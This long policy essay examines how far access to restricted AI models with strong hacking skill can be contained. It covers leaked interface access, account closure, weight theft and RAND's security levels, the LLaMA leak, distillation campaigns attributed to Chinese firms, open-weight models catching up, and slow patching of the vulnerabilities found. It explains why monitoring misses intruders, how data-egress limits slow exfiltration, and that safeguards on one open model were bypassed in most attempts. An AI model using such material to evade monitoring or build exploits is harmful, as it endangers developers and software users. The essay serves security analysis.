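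The group's two weeks of use give a rough idea of how weak the monitoring was. If Anthropic had a 20% chance of catching the group on any given day, the chance of missing it for 14 days in a row would be 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%. With a 5% daily chance, it would be 49%. Unless the group was very lucky, Anthropic's daily chance of catching it was therefore well below 20%.

More sensitive alarms also produce more false ones, because honest people travel, change laptops and take on new projects. Suppose 5,000 people have access and an alarm goes off wrongly for one in 1,000 of them each day, which makes five false alarms a day, or 1,825 a year. If five people a year leak access and the alarm catches every one, only about one alarm in 366 is genuine. A small team could still phone five users a day, but the same rate among the 50,000 people on the vendors' rating platforms would mean 50 calls a day.

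Misuse that takes many requests is easier to notice. Distillation is an example, since copying a model's abilities requires a large number of its answers. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was distillation. Other misuse of these models may have been rare, or Anthropic may have missed misuse that was easier to hide.

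### Closing an account

A developer can withdraw access within minutes once it knows whose access to withdraw. At OpenAI, changes to a project's permissions take effect within about 15 minutes. Anthropic took 90 minutes to withdraw access in April, but it also fixed the underlying flaw that day. Without that fix, the contractors could have obtained another key after losing the first.

Access can also end automatically. Members of Anthropic's programme must replace their API keys at least every seven days, so someone who steals a key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average. From 15 December, Defense Access will stop allowing such keys and rely on safer ways of signing in. These measures help against outsiders who find a lost key, but much less against a contractor, who receives new credentials whenever the old ones expire and can share them again.

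Withdrawing access can affect legitimate users too. If an organisation with Red Team Access exceeds its limit of 75 users, Anthropic suspends the programme in all the organisation's workspaces until the organisation is back within the limit. When OpenAI discovered a fault in its identity checks, it removed Daybreak Blue from the people affected, who had to apply again. It apologised and said the mistake was its own. Some of them may have been security researchers doing urgent work, but leaving unverified people with access would have defeated the purpose of the checks.

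### What an intruder keeps

Closing an account does not delete answers the user has saved, and any vulnerabilities or exploits in them stay useful until people install a fix. An attacker who has already used an exploit may also have left a hidden way back into the victim's network, which can still work after the account is closed and the software is fixed.

Repairs can take a long time. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious vulnerabilities that it had found in open-source software with Mythos Preview, and maintainers had fixed 75 (14%). Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. The share fixed was bound to rise, because maintainers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public and most of that time remained. But some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to slow down.

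Those vulnerabilities were at least being reported to someone who could fix them. An intruder who found a different one with Mythos Preview could keep it secret, and it might stay open until somebody else noticed it, which took 27 years for the OpenBSD flaw.

A saved description of a flaw is still useful to an intruder who has lost access, because a weaker model such as Opus 4.8 can often reproduce the flaw from it. But Opus 4.8 rarely produced a full exploit in Anthropic's tests, so an intruder who had saved a description but no exploit would still lose a great deal when the account was cut off.

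With complete logs, a developer could limit this damage by listing every vulnerability the model had described to the intruder and asking maintainers to fix those first. If the logs showed that the intruder had only used the model to build simple websites, there would be nothing to fix. But the developer has to discover the intrusion before the logs are deleted. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, if the company discovered an intruder after 45 days, it would have lost the first 15 days of conversations, except for any that its automated systems had flagged.

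## When a copy escapes

Controls on accounts, requests and logs do nothing against someone who has copied a model's weights and runs it privately.

### What the holder of a copy can do

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, concluded that a thief who has a model's weights needs only its architecture (the way its parts fit together) and enough computing power to use it freely. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimated that the computing power to run the model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

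The largest models take up terabytes, so a thief could not simply run one on a laptop. Holding one terabyte would take at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A hobbyist would probably have to rent the chips from a cloud company, which might ask questions, but a criminal group or a government could buy its own.

A stolen copy would come without the developer's classifiers, and the thief could train away most of the model's own refusals, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5.6-Cyber. The thief would have less expertise than OpenAI, but could keep trying for months without anyone noticing.

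A stolen copy also lasts longer than leaked interface access. Suppose a developer ends an interface leak after two weeks, as in April, while a stolen copy gives its holder an unusual advantage for 50 weeks, until similar models are common. The copy provides 25 times as many weeks of use as the interface leak even if the thief never shares it, and 2,500 times as many if 100 people end up with copies. For both kinds of leak to cause the same expected amount of outside use, the developer would have to make theft of the weights at least 25 times less likely than an interface leak.

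How far a copy spreads depends on who takes it. An intelligence service would probably keep a stolen model to itself, since sharing it would help rivals and might reveal the theft. A hobbyist who thinks everyone deserves access might publish it, and could not take it back.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023 Meta, Facebook's parent company, offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. Researchers had to request access and accept a licence that prohibited commercial use. Unlike Glasswing's partners, the researchers Meta approved received the models' weights.

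A week later, someone posted a link to the whole set on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people downloading a file also send pieces of it to each other, so there is no central copy to delete. Users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described LLaMA as the most powerful model of its kind yet released to the public. Its largest version had 65 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). At two bytes each, they would take up 130 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap hard drive.

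Meta sent takedown requests. On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) complained to GitHub about one project and alleged that most or all of the copies other users had made of it were also infringing. GitHub applied the notice, which almost certainly concerned LLaMA, to all 403 repositories in the network. Such requests work on companies that obey the law and have a known address. They don't remove copies from private computers, and anyone who has a copy can upload it again.

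By then the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that could run the smallest version on an ordinary laptop. Meta's restriction on access to the original had lasted a week. In July 2023 Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download, with a licence that allowed most commercial uses.

Nobody seems to have traced a major disaster to the leaked models, but this is weak evidence of what would happen if Mythos 5 leaked. LLaMA was known mainly for outperforming GPT-3, a model from 2020, and could not find and exploit unknown flaws in operating systems.

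RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time had leaked irreversibly. The two were LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had deliberately given outsiders the weights. These leaks are good evidence that a developer should not do this with a model it wants to contain, but they do not show how hard it is to steal weights kept on guarded servers.

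### RAND's five security levels

To judge how well a developer guards its weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Its researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and raiding the building, and estimated which attackers could use each one. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the most capable attacker a system at each level should be able to stop.

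| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Two-step logins, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
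| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network |

RAND also called for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 30% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and 0.007% with eight. These figures assume that the layers are fully independent, which real ones rarely are. For example, an attacker might get past several layers at once by bribing an administrator who can switch them off.

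The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also said the weights could not be secure unless very few people, perhaps a few dozen, were authorised to access them, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

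Models like Mythos Preview may have made RAND's security levels out of date. RAND associated large stocks of unknown vulnerabilities mainly with states, and designed SL4 partly to withstand them. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find several dozen flaws in OpenBSD for under $20,000, which many criminal groups could afford. A group with unauthorised access to a restricted model might therefore be able to attack a developer in ways that RAND expected mainly from states. Developers can use the same models to find their own flaws first, but they also have to fix them before attackers exploit them.

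### Which level developers have reached

Developers do not usually announce a level on RAND's scale. The clearest claim comes from Anthropic, which in May 2025 introduced a standard meant to protect its weights from sophisticated attackers other than states. The company described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Its policy covered criminal gangs, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but excluded sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. The standard is close to RAND's SL3, which does not make the same exception for insiders.

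In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun work on SL4 and some were much further behind. She also said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops, which would not meet even SL2. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants American developers to be able to deploy SL5 within three years. Her estimate is informed but personal, and she has a professional interest in better security.

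Nobody seems to have published a comparable rating for 2026, but later work suggests that developers still fall short of SL5. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, concluded that states pose threats to AI companies that no company can handle alone. Its top priority was a government strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI. The paper discloses that several contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations. A separate group has published the first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, so people are still working out what SL5 would require.

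Anthropic's security drive in 2026 may have raised its level of protection. But its models also run on other companies' cloud platforms, so the models' security depends partly on those companies' staff and buildings.

### Why limits on outgoing data help

The size of the weights makes them easier to protect than a password or a page of code. A developer can limit how much data leaves the computers that hold them. The time needed to copy the weights over the network is then:

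time = size of the weights / permitted rate

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a one-terabyte model on a system that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. If a thief could use all of that traffic, copying the model would take one day. If checks on the traffic cut the thief's share to 0.5%, or 5 gigabytes a day, it would take 200 days. The limit has to apply to all outgoing traffic combined, because a thief who can use 100 servers at once needs only a hundredth of the time.

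A slower theft gives the developer more chances to notice. If the developer had a 5% chance of noticing each day, it would catch a one-day theft 5% of the time, a ten-day theft 40% of the time and a 200-day theft almost every time. In practice, the daily chance would probably be lower for the slowest theft, since a small stream of data is harder to spot than a large one. Delay also helps when nobody notices, because Anthropic expected rivals to catch up within a year. By the time a 200-day theft was complete, much of the model's advantage might be gone.

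Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in 2025 but called them preliminary. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A popular model has to send out a great deal of data to answer its customers. A restricted model with 200 customers could operate under a much tighter limit than one with millions of users, but Anthropic gives up that advantage when it sells the same weights to the public as Fable 5.

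Network limits also do not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building or taking a second copy that the company forgot to protect. RAND warned that extra protection against one kind of theft does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone breaking into a developer's systems and taking the weights of a leading closed model. Anthropic said nobody took weights in the vendor incident it disclosed in August.

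This is reassuring about thieves who would publish or sell what they took, because someone would probably have noticed a copy of Claude or GPT on the internet. It is much weaker evidence about states. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such intruders often go unnoticed for years.

A White House memo of 23 April by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, described distillation, in which groups send requests to a model and collect its answers. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes the memo's account of the method, which involved tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaks. Some news coverage of the memo could give the impression that China has already taken the weights. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting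 industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described foreign groups "cracking into" American networks to extract leading models.

### How distillation makes a partial copy

Distillation requires only access to a model's interface. The distiller writes many prompts about an ability it wants, such as writing software, and collects a stronger model's answers. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's attempts or write tasks for it to practise on. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The 2026 accusations are that companies did it to competitors' models without permission.

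The result is a new model with different weights, which learns to imitate the stronger model on the kinds of requests in the sample but may do much worse on others. Kratsios wrote that such models do not match the full abilities of the originals. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he also argued that companies relying on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the results. He meant this partly as a warning to the distillers, and he had an interest in making their models sound unreliable.

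Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The distiller does not get the original's classifiers. Refusals could carry over if the distiller included them in the training data, but a company that wants a coding assistant has little reason to collect them, and one that wants a hacking tool would want to leave them out.

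To directly copy Mythos 5's skill at building exploits, a distiller would need many examples of it doing so. Fable 5 would be a poor source of these, since it passes requests about hacking to the weaker Opus 4.8. But Anthropic's researchers attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, a distiller who copied Fable 5's ordinary programming might get some of the hacking skill as well. How much they would get is unknown, but the amount largely determines whether a developer can sell a safe version of a restricted model without gradually giving away the restricted abilities.

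The April group could hardly have distilled Mythos Preview unnoticed. The smallest distillation campaign Anthropic described in February involved over 150,000 exchanges. Matching that in two weeks would have meant sending a request about every eight seconds, day and night. Even weak monitoring should detect that rate from a contractor's account.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies allegedly reached Claude through the same kind of resellers that serve individual Chinese customers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

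Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses and other technical details, and had linked DeepSeek's to specific researchers. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step, which makes better training material than the answer alone. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive ways to handle questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train a model to avoid those subjects. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

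The US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA made broader accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September. They accused six named companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The table compares Anthropic's figures with the agencies' allegations, as summarised in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

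| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic in February | The agencies' allegations in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Extracting written reasoning and other training data |
| Alibaba | No figure | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
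| StepFun | No figure | Copying reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | No figure | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government ordered them. They advised developers to detect distillation, share what they learn and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. This is a serious drawback, especially for a security team that relies on the answers to fix its software.

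Defense One reported that Kratsios had accused Moonshot in July of trying to copy Fable. If he was right, a Chinese developer was distilling the public version of a restricted model within weeks of its release. Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot in February concerned earlier versions of Claude.

### How the Chinese side responds

China's Commerce Ministry rejected such accusations in a statement translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The ministry called them a double standard with no evidence or legal basis. It argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain it, that some were already among the world's best, and that Chinese companies had done years of basic research. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the September advisory as an attack on China's progress in AI. None of the six companies answered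 The Next Web's requests for comment.

The complaint about missing evidence is partly justified. Anthropic and the agencies described their evidence but did not publish the records that would let outsiders check it. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, and it used the February announcement to defend those limits. But the amount of detail makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the campaigns, and the three agencies later accused the same three companies.

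The argument from timing is weaker. If Anthropic's account of MiniMax is accurate, a distiller can start collecting a model's answers the day after it comes out and use them to train a model already in progress, so a short gap between releases would not rule out distillation.

The charge of a double standard is partly fair. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pointed out the irony that Anthropic had trained its models on huge amounts of internet text without asking permission, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). This may weaken Anthropic's complaint that competitors took its work, but it doesn't make copying a model that can build exploits any less dangerous.

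### How much distillation explains

CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training left out the cost of data it had obtained by distillation. In Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

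Distilled answers can make up only a small part of a leading model's training data by volume. DeepSeek reported training the model behind the $5.6 million figure on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even 100 billion distilled tokens would be less than 1% of that. The company would still have needed chips, engineers and a vast amount of other text.

A small amount of good material can have a large effect near the end of training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, which is where answers from a stronger model are most useful. Training on those answers, known as distillation, probably saves a capable company much time and money on the last stages, but it doesn't explain how the company got through the earlier ones. If so, stopping distillation would only delay Chinese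 developers, and nobody has published a good estimate of how long.

### Whether weights are easier to contain than access

For most attackers, weights are much harder to obtain than interface access. A restricted model has no value unless customers can use it, but they don't need a copy. Perhaps a few dozen employees need access to the weights, while thousands of people may need the interface. The April group reached Mythos Preview on its first day by guessing a location. To get the weights, the group would have had to break into the servers that hold them and copy an enormous file unnoticed, and nothing suggests that it could have.

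A developer that really meets SL3 can expect to keep its weights from hobbyists, most criminals and most of its own employees, at least for the year or so that its lead might last. It cannot expect to keep them from the most capable states. RAND did not think this possible in 2024, and no developer has since shown that it can.

However, a state may not need to steal the weights to use the model. Bribing someone at an approved company, or getting a spy hired by a vendor, would be cheaper and might provide months of use. The main reason to steal the weights would be privacy, since a state planning a serious attack would not want Anthropic to read its prompts. Good monitoring of the interface could make the weights a more attractive target, so a developer that improves its monitoring should also improve the security of its weights.

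Guarding a restricted model's weights and vetting its users don't prevent people from distilling its public version. A developer can slow them down by closing accounts and hiding the model's reasoning, but distillers need only a large number of answers, which anyone can buy.

Developers also have to protect the methods they used to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can pass to a rival in a brief conversation. According to Axios, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A limit on outgoing data would not stop an employee from taking what they remember about the training to a job elsewhere.

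## How long an ability stays exclusive

Even perfect containment of a model may not keep its abilities exclusive. If nobody had misused a login for Mythos Preview, copied its weights or distilled it, other developers would still have kept improving their own models. Once one of them published the weights of a model with the same hacking skill, anyone could use that skill without access to Anthropic's model.

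An ability stops being exclusive once any developer publishes the weights of a model that has it. Suppose five developers reach an ability and each has a 20% chance of publishing the weights within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between controlling the most advanced models at any given time and controlling a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. The most advanced models need more and more computing power, so few organisations can build them. But once somebody has reached a fixed level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about the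 traces in ordinary soil.

The price of hacking help from AI has fallen. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months later. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

### How quickly others caught up

OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The difference between the top two is probably too small to mean much. (The 73% that AISI first reported for Mythos Preview presumably came from a different set of tasks.) OpenAI kept the weights private, so it could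 still monitor its users and close their accounts. But a second company's customers and vendors could now leak access to a model this capable.

Open-weight models took longer. In July AISI reported that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview had been first to finish, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

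AISI cautioned that open-weight models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, but Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety testing. Z.ai published them on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, 20 weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own page for *GLM-5.3* states that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability had "developed faster than we expected".

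Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 and concluded, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, could. GLM-5.3 produced exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, a Spanish-language article on the findings. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if people think open-weight models are dangerous, but it also had a reason not to admit that a free model nearly matched its restricted one.

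The research group Epoch AI rated GLM-5.3 less highly. In October, its *Open-weight models* placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier on the group's index of hacking ability. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview was announced, so GLM-5.3 had probably not caught up with it on this measure.

A later model leaves much less doubt. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the older ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, which is slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's figures. Neither model could finish AISI's hardest simulation.

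| When in 2026 | Weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview | What became available | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Under 4 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's customers |
| 9 June | 9 | Fable 5, with hacking requests sent to a weaker model | The public |
| 25 August | 20 | GLM-5.3's weights | Anyone with enough computing power |
| November | 30–34 | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | Anyone with enough computing power |

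Anthropic therefore held the ability exclusively for less than a month, and attackers had to wait 20 to 34 weeks for a model of this kind that they could run privately. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports a similar estimate from AISI's Andrew Strait, who suggested in June that open models were perhaps five to seven months behind. A lag of a full year would have delayed such a model until April 2027.

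Anthropic had released stronger models by November, so it was still ahead. But someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers only needs a model that is good enough to do it, not the best one available.

### What small public models could find in April

Some critics thought the ability was never exclusive. The strongest evidence for this came from a widely reported test by the security startup Aisle, which tried small models on the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes isolating the function that contained a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and telling eight models where the function's data came from. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. One small model also worked out the much subtler 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD.

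But a model that reports a vulnerability in all code will also find every real flaw. At a reader's suggestion, Fort retested models on the repaired FreeBSD code, and most of them still reported a vulnerability. Only one of six was right in all three attempts on both the flawed and the repaired code. Fort argued that this was why the system around a model, which checks its answers, matters more than the model.

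Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) made the task harder by giving models the whole file, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, tested three leading commercial models and two open-weight ones, running each model eight times on each flaw. None of the 80 attempts was completely correct, but three named the right function as their main finding and explained part of the problem. The models did much better when Semgrep gave them only the relevant function, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in choosing where to look. However, Semgrep used a simple prompt, and the same models might have done better in a better system.

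Aisle has since given some evidence that it can. In one FreeBSD release cycle, Aisle counted three publicly recorded vulnerabilities found by its own system and three found by Anthropic. Aisle sells that system and chose the comparison, but outsiders can check the public record.

Aisle's tests provide less evidence about exploits. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares them to asking someone to describe a lockpick without making one. To attack FreeBSD, Mythos Preview had to fit over 1,000 bytes of instructions into a space of about 304, so it split them across 15 requests. None of the small models suggested this. Several gave other methods that looked plausible, but Fort did not test them.

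In April, experts with a good system could already find many serious flaws using public models. Mythos Preview offered much more to people without such a system and to anyone who wanted a finished exploit. Restricting access therefore withheld less than Anthropic's announcement implied, but it did withhold the abilities attackers would find most useful.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner argues that the delay before an ability spreads is still worth having. She calls it an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Defenders can use the new model to find and fix flaws. They can also plan how to recover from a large attack, or help the operators of power and water systems improve their security.

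Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the spread of an ability, for example by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting the ability earlier, so that preparation starts before the first model has it.

Toner opposes the proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to restrict an ability forever. She argues that as the cost of building a dangerous model falls, a government would have to watch more and more people and computers to stop anyone building one, and would still fail. She admits that a buffer may be too short, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in public hands much better at hacking. Such improvements can happen quickly. In about ten weeks, further training turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 and more than doubled its scores on exploitation tests.

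Anthropic uses the same reasoning to justify Glasswing. It wrote in its May update that other companies would soon have similar models and that Glasswing gave the most important defenders an advantage before then. If that is right, the restriction should be judged by how much defenders fixed during those 20 to 34 weeks.

### How much defenders fixed in time

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities (those they rated high or critical). Most partners had each found hundreds in their own software. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Opus 4.6.

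Nobody has published how many of the 10,000 the partners fixed. They probably fixed a much larger share than volunteers did in open-source software, because a company can order its engineers to repair its own code. Businesses using Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product that runs on a public model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

The record of open-source fixes is public and much worse. By 22 May, 45 days after Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them (14%).

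That figure is too low, partly because Anthropic sent the reports gradually. A maintainer who received one on 20 May had only two days to act before the count. Anthropic also undercounts fixes because maintainers sometimes don't announce them.

A fix rate based only on reported flaws is too high because most of the flaws had not been reported. Mythos Preview had marked 6,202 open-source findings as serious. Specialists checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 62.4% as real and serious. At that rate, about 3,870 of the 6,202 would be serious flaws, and 75 fixes would cover 1.9% of them. An attacker with a similar model could look for any of the 3,870, whether or not Anthropic had told the maintainer.

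Later figures cover flaws of every severity, so the 22 May baseline must also cover every severity. Coopersmith (2026) copied that day's totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The September figures come from an outside audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

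| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share of reported flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,500 | 421 | 17% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The share fell between September and November because Anthropic roughly doubled the number of reports, and many of the new ones were only weeks old. Following a single batch of reports over time would avoid that problem, but Anthropic doesn't publish fixes by batch. Its totals still give an upper limit on the share fixed. Even if all 629 fixes by 2 November were for flaws Anthropic reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of that batch in more than five months. Leaving out the 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn by September would raise the limit to 47%.

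Some of the rest will never need fixing. By 22 May Anthropic had sent 1,129 reports without checking them first, often at maintainers' request, so some were false alarms. Others describe real flaws that an attacker could not normally reach.

Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found other reasons for caution. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings in one group as high or critical, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same findings. Eighteen flaws had already been fixed before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, but its detailed ledger showed only 202. On the lower count, maintainers had fixed about 8% of reported flaws by early September instead of 17%.

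Most of the open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic blamed a shortage of people who can check reports and write fixes. Maintainers fixed about 208 flaws between early September and 2 November, or roughly 100 a month. At that pace, they would need more than three years to fix the 4,458 reported flaws that had no known fix.

Counting flaws can overstate the problem, because fixing a few in software that millions of people use may matter more than fixing hundreds in obscure projects. Attackers also won't necessarily find the same flaws as Anthropic.

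But a fix can also help attackers. Open-source developers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and anyone can compare it with the old code to see what was wrong. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits would have needed only one click from a victim. Installing updates quickly therefore matters even more than before, but Anthropic's totals count a flaw as fixed whether or not anyone has installed the update.

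### What an early leak costs

If a restriction is meant to give defenders a head start, an early leak does harm by shortening that head start. The head start over any particular attacker is the time between the defenders getting the model and that attacker getting something equally good. For Mythos Preview, it was at least 20 weeks, plus the few weeks before the announcement when the launch partners already had the model.

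If someone had published the weights on 7 April, defenders would have lost their whole 20-week lead over everybody. The group that got in that day had interface access for two weeks. Even if its members had been criminals, defenders would have lost about a tenth of their lead, and only over that group. The group's source said the group had built simple websites, and if it did nothing else, defenders lost none of their lead.

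Criminals could have kept much of their advantage after losing access. Suppose a criminal group had spent the two weeks building exploits for 20 flaws in open-source software. If maintainers fixed 17% of those flaws by the end of August, about 17 exploits would still have worked when GLM-5.3 came out. The number might have been higher, because nobody would have reported the flaws that only the criminals had found.

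A leak on the first day differs from one in the eighteenth week mainly in how long the attackers have the ability before everyone else does. A criminal group that got in on the first day and stayed unnoticed would have had it for 20 weeks, compared with two for a group that got in during the eighteenth. For open-source software, the difference in unfixed flaws was modest, because maintainers had fixed so few by the eighteenth week.

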